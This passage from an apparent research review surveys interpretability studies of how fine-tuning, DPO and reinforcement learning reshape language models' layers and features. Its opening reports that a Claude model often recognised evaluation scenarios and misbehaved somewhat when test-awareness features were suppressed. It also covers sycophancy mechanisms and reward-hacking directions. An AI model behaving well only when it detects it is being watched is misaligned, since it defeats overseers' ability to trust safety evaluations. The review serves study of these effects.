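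This matters because a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is being watched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic then suppressed the four features and ten other directions related to tests or fiction, one at a time. Each suppression made the model mention testing less often. Some also caused misbehaviour, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing ten random features caused none. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without any intervention.

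The effect was a few per cent at most on scenarios about sabotaging research, and zero on scenarios about financial crime. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final model when Anthropic suppressed the same directions. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it. Anthropic can't rule out that some of the directions mix recognition of tests with good behaviour, in which case suppressing them would remove both.

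Anthropic also included a section on unsupervised model comparison in a later system card. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. This finding describes the finished model, so researchers would need to compare checkpoints to show how much of the ability came from post-training.

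### New features or old ones

Post-training could create new features, or it could change how often or in which situations the model uses existing ones. Crosscoder results seem to favour the second possibility, since about 99% of the features in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison were shared by both models. Kassem and colleagues also found that adding the direction for emergent misalignment to the starting model made it misaligned. The starting model's later layers could therefore already respond to that direction, even if the model rarely used it.

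Features that seem unique to one model may exist in both. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so it can't easily represent a feature that the two models use on different texts. Suppose a base model has a refusal feature that is active when a character in a story refuses something, and the tuned model uses the same feature when a user asks for help with a crime. The crosscoder may list two features, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this error with synthetic data, where features that were rarely active in both models at once appeared to be exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish new features from old ones that are active on different texts after tuning.

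*Rewriting or Reweighting?* approaches the question without sparse autoencoders. It selects a small set of MLP units whose activity predicts a behaviour, then finds the main directions along which their activity varies. If the columns of $U_0$ and $U_t$ are $r$ such directions before and after training, their overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{r}\|U_0^\top U_t\|_F^2.$$

The overlap between two sets of directions is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if their spaces are perpendicular. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B to become more or less repetitive, and more or less sycophantic. The average overlap with the base model was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. The paper calls the SFT pattern rewriting and the DPO pattern reweighting.

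"Rewriting" may be too strong even for SFT. After training, the study also measured how well the base model's directions separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. In the four SFT runs, the base model's directions achieved 81–97% as much separation as the new ones, so the old structure was still useful.

The DPO runs may have preserved more because they changed the behaviour less. On one of the paper's measures of sycophancy, the SFT model trained to be more sycophantic scored 0.886 and the one trained to be less sycophantic scored 0.442. The corresponding DPO models scored 0.370 and 0.342, so the direction of training made little difference with DPO. A fairer test would compare SFT and DPO checkpoints whose behaviour had changed by the same amount. It would also include other preference methods, and a later section compares six of these.

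## Testing which layers cause the behaviour

Researchers commonly intervene on the model in one of three ways to test which layers cause a behaviour, because drift maps, probes and crosscoders can't show this. Patching copies hidden states from one checkpoint into another. Layer swapping copies weights instead. The third way is to add something to the hidden states (steering) or remove something from them (ablation). A layer can look essential in one of these tests and unimportant in another.

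### Patching hidden states

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layers make the flattery model flatter. They take a prompt in which a user shares a weak poem and write two replies, one flattering and one honest. Each checkpoint assigns a probability to each reply, and the preference margin is

$$m = \log p(\text{flattering} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{honest} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Because the replies are fixed, both checkpoints process the same tokens, and every hidden state in one has a counterpart in the other.

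The margin is −1 in the starting model, which prefers the honest reply, and +3 in the tuned model. The researcher records the tuned model's states after layer 18 for every token, then runs the starting model on the same text and replaces its layer-18 states with the recorded ones. The starting model's own layers 19 to 24 finish the computation. If the margin is now +2, the share recovered is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{tuned}} - m_{\text{start}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 75\%.$$

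Patching in the other direction, from the starting model into the tuned one, tests whether the flattery disappears.

The ratio is unreliable when the two models have similar margins. If the tuned model's margin were −0.9, a patched margin of −0.5 would count as 500% recovery. It is safer to average the margins over many prompts before dividing, and to report the margins as well.

### Why the percentages do not add up

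Repeating the test at four layers might give these results:

| Layer patched | Margin after patching | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.6 | 10% |
| 12 | +1.0 | 50% |
| 18 | +2.0 | 75% |
| 24 | +3.0 | 100% |

The shares add up to 235% because they overlap. The state after layer 18 contains the effects of every change training made in layers 1 to 18. Patching that state at every token is equivalent to running the tuned model's first 18 layers followed by the starting model's last six.

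Patching layer 24 replaces everything the starting model has computed and leaves only its output stage. Doing this recovers almost all of the behaviour in any model, so the 100% recovery is not evidence that layer 24 matters.

The increases from row to row do add up to 100%. They are 10, 40, 25 and 25 points, which suggests that layers 7 to 12 contribute most. But each increase depends on the layers below being tuned and the layers above being original, so patching from the top down could divide the 100% differently.

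A researcher can also patch only what one layer adds to the residual stream. This leaves out what earlier layers added, but changes in those layers can still affect the result, because the tuned layer computed its addition from the input it received in the tuned model.

### A claim that preferences depend on one layer

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) argues that preference tuning acts through a few middle layers and a few directions. It compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Copying the Instruct model's states into the base model raised the margin in favour of the preferred responses, mostly when the states were copied at the middle layers.

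Chaudhury then tried to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer, using LASSO, a regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, −0.18. The negative sign means that a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this layer carries the preference.

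LASSO is also a poor way to count important layers. Neighbouring layers share most of their accumulated differences, so their distances are strongly correlated. When several predictors are correlated, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the others, even if all of them matter equally.

The claim about directions comes from a test at layer 9, where Chaudhury reduced the Instruct model's states to their four strongest directions before patching them in. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. According to the text, these four directions explain about 15% of the variance, but the ratio in the table is 0.986. If the table is right, the four directions reproduce nearly the whole state, including what the two models have in common. Extracting the directions from the difference between the models would be a better test of whether tuning is low-rank.

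The effect is also suspiciously large. If 160 is a change in log-probability, as it appears to be, response length could explain much of it. Suppose a patch damages the model and lowers the log-probability of every token by 1. If the rejected response is 160 tokens longer than the preferred one, the margin rises by 160 without any change in what the model prefers. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length would reduce this problem.

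Patching the late layers had little effect, which is also odd, because patching the last layer at every token should have recovered nearly the whole difference between the models. The patch may have covered only some tokens, or the two models' margins may have barely differed.

The study therefore offers some evidence that middle-layer states can raise the margin in one small model. It doesn't show that preference tuning changed only those layers, since their states also contain the effects of earlier changes. It also doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning but labels it DPO in a figure.

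### Swapping weights

Layer swapping gives a more direct test of what training did to a layer's own parameters. If a researcher puts the tuned layer 10 into the starting model, that layer receives input from the original layers 1 to 9, so any effect must come from layer 10's weights.

However, a layer may work badly with neighbours from another checkpoint. Suppose the starting model's layer 10 writes a signal as (1, 0) and layer 11 reads the first coordinate. Training could change both layers so that layer 10 writes (0, 1) and layer 11 reads the second coordinate. The model's behaviour would stay the same, but swapping only one of the tuned layers into the starting model would harm it, because layer 11 would read 0. Testing each hybrid on ordinary text helps detect such damage.

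Layers can also depend on each other or duplicate each other's effects. Suppose training changes layers A and B. The table shows how much flattery each hybrid produces if flattery requires both changes, and if either change alone is enough.

| Hybrid | Both changes necessary | Either change enough |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model with tuned A | 0% | 100% |
| Starting model with tuned B | 0% | 100% |
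| Tuned model with original A | 0% | 100% |
| Tuned model with original B | 0% | 100% |

When changes to two layers contribute to a behaviour, swapping one layer at a time can make both look irrelevant. This happens if the behaviour needs both changes and researchers add single tuned layers to the original model, or if either change is enough and they restore single original layers in the tuned model. Researchers therefore need to swap layers in both directions.

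LoRA makes swapping easy, because switching off the adapters in a layer returns it to its starting weights. In a later revision of *Hierarchical Alignment*, Zhang and Dong (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, using adapters in every layer, then switched off the adapters in all but one third of the layers. The table shows how much of the improvement in DPO loss on held-out comparisons remained.

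| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 76.5% | 29.1% | 121.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 64.5% | 12.7% | 126.9% |

The middle third preserved the most in both models. The sums exceed 100%, so the parts partly duplicate each other's effect on the loss.

The results differed when another language model rated the models' own answers. In Llama, switching off the first third lowered the average rating by 0.455 on a scale from 1 to 5, while switching off the middle third made no clear difference. The layers that matter most for scoring fixed responses may therefore differ from those that matter most for writing good answers.

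### Hybrids for visual reasoning

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) call their method "Frankenstein-style" because it builds models from parts of others. They studied three public training recipes for models that process images and text. Each recipe provides an SFT checkpoint and a later checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning. They divided the layers into thirds and built a model for every combination of thirds from the two checkpoints.

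One of their tests used mathematics problems without images. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each hybrid scored than the SFT checkpoint.

| Layers from the RL checkpoint | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | −5 | +19 | +4 |
| Middle third | +2 | −4 | +5 |
| Last third | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| First and middle | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| First and last | −5 | +12 | +7 |
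| Middle and last | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| All | 0 | +2 | +7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning consistently improves the middle and late layers. Only the hybrid with both sets of layers improved in all three recipes on both this test and a test of connecting images to reasoning. The second test counts a problem as solved only if the model answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it.

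But the hybrid with the first and middle thirds did almost as well. It showed a gain in every result except the 0 in the table, and its average gain on the second test was slightly larger. The evidence is therefore better for the middle layers than for the late ones.

The MMR1 results are particularly hard to explain as a transfer of what the model learned from reinforcement learning. The first third alone raised the score by 19 points, although the complete RL checkpoint gained only 2. OpenMMReasoner's RL checkpoint made no gain on this test, so there was no improvement to locate. All the scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test of about 100 questions. A score of 60% would then have a standard error of about 5 points, larger than many of the differences in the table.

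The team also repeated the reinforcement learning for one recipe with a third of the layers frozen:

| Training | Vision | Image to reasoning | Text-only reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| RL on all layers | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| RL with first third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| RL with middle third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| RL with last third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that updates to the late layers are necessary for the gains. With the last third of the layers frozen, the model still gained the full 8 points in text-only reasoning and 6 of the 8 points in connecting images to reasoning. Freezing the middle third lowered the vision score, which counts answers that are right with the image and wrong without it, but gave the highest score for text-only reasoning.

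Freezing layers would be an imperfect test even if the results were clearer. When some layers can't change, the others may learn to compensate, so a gain that remains after freezing doesn't show that changes to those layers contributed nothing in the original run.

### Adding or removing a direction

Adding a direction tests whether later layers respond to it, and removing one tests whether the behaviour depends on it. For a direction $\hat{v}$ of length 1, the two changes are

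$$h' = h + \alpha\hat{v} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0), adding 2 units gives (5, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4).

Removing a direction from a state can push the state far outside its usual range. Suppose states have an average component of 12 along the flattery direction before a flattering reply and 10 before an honest one. Removing the direction sets the component to 0 in both cases, a value that the later layers may never have received. Setting it to 10 instead would also remove the difference, but would disturb the model less.

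A fall in the behaviour after removal also isn't enough by itself to show cause, because removal may damage other abilities. When Beigi and colleagues removed their reward-hacking directions, more programs simply failed.

The same approach works for whole layers. Li and colleagues skipped layers in the model before its post-training, passing each skipped layer's input on unchanged. Performance on mathematics fell most when they skipped late layers. This shows which layers the original model needs for mathematics, but not where reinforcement learning later changes the model.

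### Installing a mechanism or strengthening one

A behaviour that appears after post-training may depend on something the base model could already do. To check for this in sycophancy, Chen and colleagues located a mechanism in the tuned model and then measured it in the base model.

They started with multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They ran each question with and without the opinion, and patched states from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion. Both runs used the same model, and the patch changed only the states at the last prompt token.

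Patching began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. A second comparison tested where the model retrieves an answer by swapping two of the answer letters, with no opinion from the user. Here patching had almost no effect before layer 17, so the user's opinion seems to take effect before the model retrieves its answer.

They then patched individual attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer's attention part. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential early heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because they had kept only the questions that the model had answered sycophantically.

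They also ablated heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero. Ablation removes everything a head does, whereas patching replaces only the part of its output that varies with the user's opinion, because the two prompts differ only in that opinion. Even so, ablating a single early head lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 percentage points, while raising it by up to 44 points when the user stated a wrong opinion.

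The same heads already had some effect in the base model. Patching one head closes part of the gap between two prompts, and each number below is the share it closes, averaged over the ten strongest heads.

| Heads | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Early heads, which carry the opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late heads, which retrieve the answer | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models. This is good evidence that post-training built on an existing mechanism, and that it strengthened the response to opinions more than it changed how the model retrieves answers.

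The strengthening may be smaller than it appears in the table. The ten early heads were chosen because they had the strongest effects in the tuned model, which favours heads whose effects were overestimated there. Across all the early heads, a regression of the tuned model's effects on the base model's gave a slope of 1.33, which suggests a more modest increase. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because the late heads show no similar gap.

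The numbers are also shares of each model's own gap between prompts. If tuning shrank that gap, a head's share could grow without its effect getting stronger, so it would help to report the unscaled effects too.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested a different mechanism, the function vector, by moving it between models. A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. To build one, they found the 20 attention heads that most helped the model follow instructions across about 50 simple tasks. They then averaged each head's output over prompts for one task and added the averages. Because the vector comes from many questions, it should represent the task rather than one particular answer.

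The researchers then added the vector to the hidden states about a third of the way through the network while the model processed a question with no instruction. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Vectors built from instructions worked much better in post-trained models than in base models.

When Davidson and colleagues added a post-trained model's vectors to its base version, accuracy rose substantially in three base models, close to the level the same vectors achieved in the post-trained models. The later layers of these base models could therefore already do the task when given the right signal. Post-training may have mainly taught the models to produce that signal from an instruction.

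The Llama-3.2 models were an exception, showing little effect or a slight loss. In OLMo-2-7B, vectors built after SFT worked better than those from the base model, and vectors built after DPO worked better still. The final reinforcement learning stage added little.

Du and colleagues, by contrast, copied states about facts from a post-trained model into its base version, and this often failed. Both the tasks and the intervention were different. Copying replaces the base model's whole state, including parts that its later layers need, while a function vector only adds to that state. A failed patch therefore doesn't prove that the base model lacks a mechanism.

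### Why studies recommend training different layers

Training only some layers tests whether changing those layers alone can produce a result. Recommendations about which layers to train vary widely. Zhao and colleagues got their best result for a 7B model by training the second fifth of its layers. Zhang and Dong changed their recommendation between versions of their paper.

The 2025 version applied DPO to one third of the layers at a time in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. It favoured training the last third because a language model judge rated those results best for grammar, logic and factual accuracy. The revised version uses a newer Qwen model, searches for layers mainly by DPO loss, and recommends starting in the middle.

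The revision also includes a control that spreads the same number of trainable weights across every layer. In the 7B and 8B models, putting these weights in the middle third gave a lower loss than spreading them out. The results from judging the models' answers were less consistent. In Llama, a judge preferred the answers from the model with the weights spread out, despite its higher loss. In a 3B Qwen model, training every layer with about three times as many weights gave a lower loss than training only the middle.

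Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, recommend training the first half of the network. They studied continued pre-training, which means further next-token training on ordinary text, and used about 262 billion tokens of Chinese text with Qwen3-0.6B. They tested the results on two sets of four-choice questions:

| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 29.40% | 28.25% |
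| All | 26.62% | 25.11% |
| Second half | 25.39% | 25.17% |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so two of the three models were close to guessing and the best was only a few points above it. The comparison also leaves out the original model's score, so it can't show whether training the first half taught the model something or merely did less damage.

Wu and colleagues used an ablation test to choose which half of the model to freeze. They set the hidden states of the context tokens to zero at one layer at a time and found that the effect on the output varied most in the early layers. They take this as a sign that these layers can absorb new training. A simpler explanation is that zeroing the context early stops later layers from using it, while by the late layers the model has already used it. The test changes hidden states, so it can't show directly how a layer would respond to changes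 in its weights.

The studies had different aims, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and Dong trained small adapters on 10,000 comparisons to change which answers a model prefers. A change in the middle layers can affect many later layers, and a small adapter leaves most of what the model already knows in place. Wu and colleagues trained long enough to overwrite a lot of earlier learning, so the best layers to train may have been those where training was least likely to overwrite it.

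The choice of blocks also affects the result, because an experiment that compares two halves can't show that the middle is best. The two recommended blocks, the first half and the middle third, both include the layers between a third and a half of the way through the network, so the recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

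## Comparing supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

Zhang and Dong trained with DPO, while Wu and colleagues used plain next-token prediction, so their recommendations may differ partly because the methods change a model in different ways. If SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning each left a recognisable pattern in the hidden states, a developer could anticipate some side effects before choosing a method. Several studies report such patterns, but few vary only the training method.

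### How DPO reduces toxic language

An early attempt to explain a single method from the inside concerned DPO and toxic text. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium and looked for the MLP units that promote toxic words. An MLP's output is a sum of vectors, one per unit, each multiplied by how active the unit is:

$$m = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

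Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic text and picked out the units whose vectors $v_i$ pointed most strongly along the probe's direction. After DPO, the model wrote much less toxic text, but these vectors had hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the hidden states so that the toxic units were less active. When the researchers made a few of these units easier to activate, the model produced toxic text again. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it.

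*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang et al., 2025) disputes how much of the effect comes from those few units. It attributes only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to toxic units in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. The rest came from shifts spread across the other MLP units, some of which wrote less in the toxic direction while others wrote more in the opposite direction.

A sum over units shows how this can happen. If $p$ is the probe's direction and the vectors stay fixed, DPO changes the MLPs' toxic output by

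$$\sum_i \Delta a_i\,(v_i \cdot p).$$

Suppose ten strongly toxic units each lower this sum by 0.02, and 4,000 other units each lower it by 0.0002. The ten units lower it by 0.2 in total and the others by 0.8, so the strongly toxic units account for a fifth of the reduction.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Reactivating a few units is enough to produce toxic text, but this doesn't show that DPO suppresses toxic text mainly by reducing their activation. Under either account, the model can still be capable of producing toxic text after DPO, but monitoring only the most toxic units would miss most of what DPO changed.

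### What to hold fixed

Neither toxicity study can say whether the pattern is specific to DPO, because that requires training the same model with another method. The methods have enough in common for such a comparison to make sense. All of them raise or lower the log-probability of some text, and for a prompt $q$ and response $o$ their updates have roughly the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_j c_j\,\nabla \log \pi(o_j \mid q, o_{<j})\right].$$

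Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for each token, $D$ is the source of the text and $c_j$ is the weight on each token. In SFT, people or other models usually wrote the text, and every weight is 1. GRPO uses the model's own answers, with positive weights for above-average ones and negative weights for the rest. DPO usually uses a fixed set of pairs, with a positive weight on the preferred response and a negative one on the rejected response. Both weights shrink towards zero as the model learns to separate the pair.

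Ordinary SFT and GRPO differ in both the text they train on and how they weight it. To separate these effects, a researcher could add a third run that samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with SFT. If this run produced the same pattern of changes across layers as GRPO, the source of the text would probably explain the pattern.

The amount of training also needs matching, and an equal number of steps may not be enough. These invented results continue the flattery example:

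| | SFT, step 100 | SFT, step 400 | DPO, step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Drift at layer 18 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

At step 400, SFT has moved the hidden states twice as far as DPO has. But when the two models are compared at points where they flatter equally often, their states have moved almost the same distance. Someone who compared only the final checkpoints would attribute the difference to the training method, when it came from how much the behaviour had changed.

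Learning rates pose a similar problem, because a rate that suits one method may barely change a model trained with another, or may damage it. Trying several rates and more than one random seed for each method would show whether a pattern comes from the method or from one setting.

### Six preference methods on three models

The broadest comparison of preference methods comes from Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six methods, using versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by AI. Besides PPO, DPO and GRPO, they included three others:

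- SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.
- ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that favours the preferred response over the rejected one.
- KTO learns from single responses labelled as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

For each response, they took the hidden state at the last token. They subtracted the rejected response's state from the preferred one's and trained a linear probe to tell this difference from its negative. The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer, with the layer in brackets.

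| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.851 (19) | 0.906 (11) | 0.938 (24) |
| PPO | 0.852 (18) | 0.907 (11) | 0.938 (22) |
| SimPO | 0.852 (18) | 0.907 (11) | 0.938 (24) |
| DPO | 0.853 (18) | 0.876 (13) | 0.908 (20) |
| ORPO | 0.855 (18) | 0.860 (25) | 0.912 (22) |
| GRPO | 0.904 (19) | 0.959 (13) | 0.967 (20) |
| KTO | 0.971 (22) | 0.980 (24) | 0.988 (25) |

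KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made preferences harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. The best layer for reading preferences was usually in the middle or upper part of the network. In Llama, which has 28 layers, it moved from layer 11 to layer 24 after KTO and to layer 25 after ORPO.

#### Readable preferences and better answers

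The probe scores were a poor guide to the quality of the models' answers. Sinha and colleagues tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. KTO raised Llama's AUROC from 0.906 to 0.980, but its MT-Bench score barely changed, from 6.33 to 6.31. DPO lowered the AUROC to 0.876, yet the MT-Bench score rose slightly to 6.45.

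ORPO was the exception on MT-Bench, where Llama's score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, and SmolLM's only from 4.84 to 4.70. The ORPO-trained Llama model still had a probe AUROC of 0.860, not far below that of the DPO model, which had no such drop on MT-Bench. A probe score can therefore stay high in a model that has almost stopped giving useful answers.

The collapse may have more to do with the learning rate than with ORPO itself. ORPO's rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate for DPO, SimPO and KTO. PPO's rate was also fairly high, at $3\times10^{-6}$, but PPO had a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The GRPO runs had no such penalty, which could help explain why GRPO changed the states more than PPO did.

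#### Why the methods may differ less than they seem to

Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's high scores to a loss that penalises bad responses more strongly than it rewards good ones, but their settings give both the same weight of 1.0, which removes that asymmetry. They also suggest that DPO disrupts existing preferences because it trains directly on the gap between two responses, but SimPO also trains on such a gap and left the probe scores unchanged.

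The probe's data may explain part of KTO's lead. The response pairs came from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback, which could mean that each method had its own test pairs. KTO's version contains separate labelled responses, so its pairs might be easier to tell apart. Testing every model on the same pairs would remove this possible confound.

Cross-validation could also have inflated the scores. Each pair appears twice in the probe's data, as $\Delta x$ with label 1 and as $-\Delta x$ with label 0. For a linear probe, these two examples carry the same information. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe was tested on an example equivalent to one it was trained on. The paper does not mention keeping both copies in the same fold.

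The feature analysis needs even more caution. Sinha and colleagues trained each sparse autoencoder on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 steps, so training would have ended before the planned 100-step learning-rate warm-up finished. They give the dictionary size as 4,096 but track features numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. They also report that ORPO lowered the median activity of Qwen's feature by 400%, but the activity cannot be negative, so it cannot fall by more than 100%.

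One study uses crosscoders to argue that DPO rotates shared features while ORPO weakens them. But 94–97% of the crosscoder features were dead at the end of training, and the cut-offs for classifying the rest differed between methods. In 17 of 18 runs, a feature counted as exclusive to the tuned model if that model's share of the decoder norm was above 0.5, so its decoder vector only had to be slightly longer for the tuned model than for the other model. For ORPO on Llama, the cut-off was 0.78, so many features that counted as shared in that run would have counted as exclusive under the cut-off used for DPO.

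The crosscoders also use activations from different layers, such as layers 10 to 12 for PPO on Llama and layers 24 to 26 for ORPO, so some of the differences between methods may be due to the choice of layers.

The study shows that training setups with different methods can leave preferences easier or harder for probes to read. It doesn't show that the methods themselves are responsible, or that the models use the information the probes detect. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did no patching or ablation. All their runs used LoRA on the attention matrices of models that had already been post-trained, so full training from a base model could produce different patterns.

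### How widely the states spread

Another possible signature is the effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the hidden states spread over. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured it on 15,000 pieces of web text, using the last token's state at the last layer. They also measured how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. If the variance along the $i$-th strongest direction is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the tenth direction has a tenth of the first one's variance when $\alpha = 1$ and a hundredth when $\alpha = 2$.

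Li and colleagues found that the effective rank in OLMo 2 and Pythia models collapsed at the start of pre-training, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. They saw these phases in intermediate layers as well as the last one. The growth coincided with the models learning short word sequences from their training data, and most of the improvement on a set of factual questions came during the later fall.

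In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, the effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. The researchers explain the rise during DPO by comparing DPO with contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate matching examples from non-matching ones and tends to spread out the network's states. DPO's loss has the same mathematical form, with the rejected response as the only non-matching example.

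RLVR also seemed to narrow the range of solutions the model could find. Li and colleagues sampled many answers to competition mathematics problems and computed pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model had a higher pass@16 than the DPO model but a lower pass@256.

The order of two models can reverse between pass@1 and pass@256. Suppose one model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. A second model solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@256 is only 50%. Training that makes a model more reliable on some problems can therefore eliminate its rare successes on others.

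It is less clear that the narrower states cause the narrower range of answers. The last layer's state directly determines the next-token probabilities, so less varied predictions could lower the effective rank there. Measuring effective rank in the middle layers at the same checkpoints would show whether the narrowing starts before the layers that prepare the output.

The order of training also makes the methods hard to compare. All three stages ran one after another on a single model, so RLVR always started from states that SFT and DPO had already spread out. The visual-reasoning recipes had the same limitation. OLMo 3's RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, would allow a better test.

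The rise in effective rank during SFT may not be general either. In the layer-wise SFT study, which used different models and texts, effective rank hardly changed. The two results may be compatible, but they give little reason to treat a rising effective rank as a sign of SFT.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo2-1B's pre-training. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, and after SFT they did better on text similar to the fine-tuning data but worse on other instructions. Later checkpoints had also trained for longer, so the experiment can't show that the higher rank made them more sensitive to the choice of data.

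### Internal connections after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning might narrow the final states while making more use of the connections inside the model. This is the picture that emerges from Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They studied the connections from each attention or MLP part to the later parts that read its output. For an output $O$ that contributes to a later input $H$, they estimated how much removing the connection would change the loss $L$:

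$$I = -\langle \nabla_H L,\; O\rangle.$$

The loss was the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the tokens in the opening part of its own answer to a mathematics problem. The analysis included only problems that both models in a pair had solved with answers of similar length.

They summarised the scores in three ways. Intensity is the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs. Entropy rises when the sizes are more evenly distributed across the bins of a histogram. Kurtosis is high when a few scores lie very far from the rest. The table compares four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on the MATH dataset, using the longest part of the answers for which they report results.

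| Starting model and method | Change in intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +7% | 0.27 to 0.29 | 303 to 189 |
| Mistral, PPO | +13% | 0.05 to 0.32 | 285 to 220 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | +24% | 0.11 to 0.20 | 1,270 to 920 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −4% | 0.11 to 0.13 | 849 to 761 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning activates more connections and makes their use more diverse, while DPO has weaker or inconsistent effects. They suggest that sampling new answers during training forces the model to use connections that SFT left unused. The DPO in this study relied on preference pairs refreshed only periodically.

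There are several exceptions on the College Math dataset. Intensity in DeepSeek-Math fell at three of the four answer lengths tested. Entropy in the Mistral model also fell at three of the four lengths, as it did in the DPO model, so entropy doesn't separate PPO from DPO there, although intensity still does.

The entropy values are also very low. If the formula uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.2 results when 95% of the connections fall into one bin and 5% into another. A change in a small minority of connections could therefore produce much of the reported increase in diversity. The term "activation" may also mislead, since the scores multiply an output by a gradient and can rise because the loss has become more sensitive to a connection, even if the connection's activity is the same.

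Only one pair of models tests DPO, and no other pair starts from the same Qwen2.5 checkpoint. DPO's weaker effects could therefore come from the starting model, the data or the amount of training. Training the same SFT checkpoint with both DPO and GRPO would compare the two methods directly. The scores also cover the whole network, so they don't identify which layers changed.

These results don't contradict the fall in effective rank during RLVR, because a model can use more of its internal connections to reach a narrower set of final states. One study also used ordinary web text as input, while the other used the models' own mathematics answers.

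### Persistent states in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, so training may change how their hidden states move from step to step. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for distinct modes in this movement. They took the hidden state at the end of each sentence, at one chosen layer per model, and compressed it to a short vector $z_j$. They then fitted a model in which each sentence belongs to one of $K$ modes, and each mode $s$ has its own rule for the next step:

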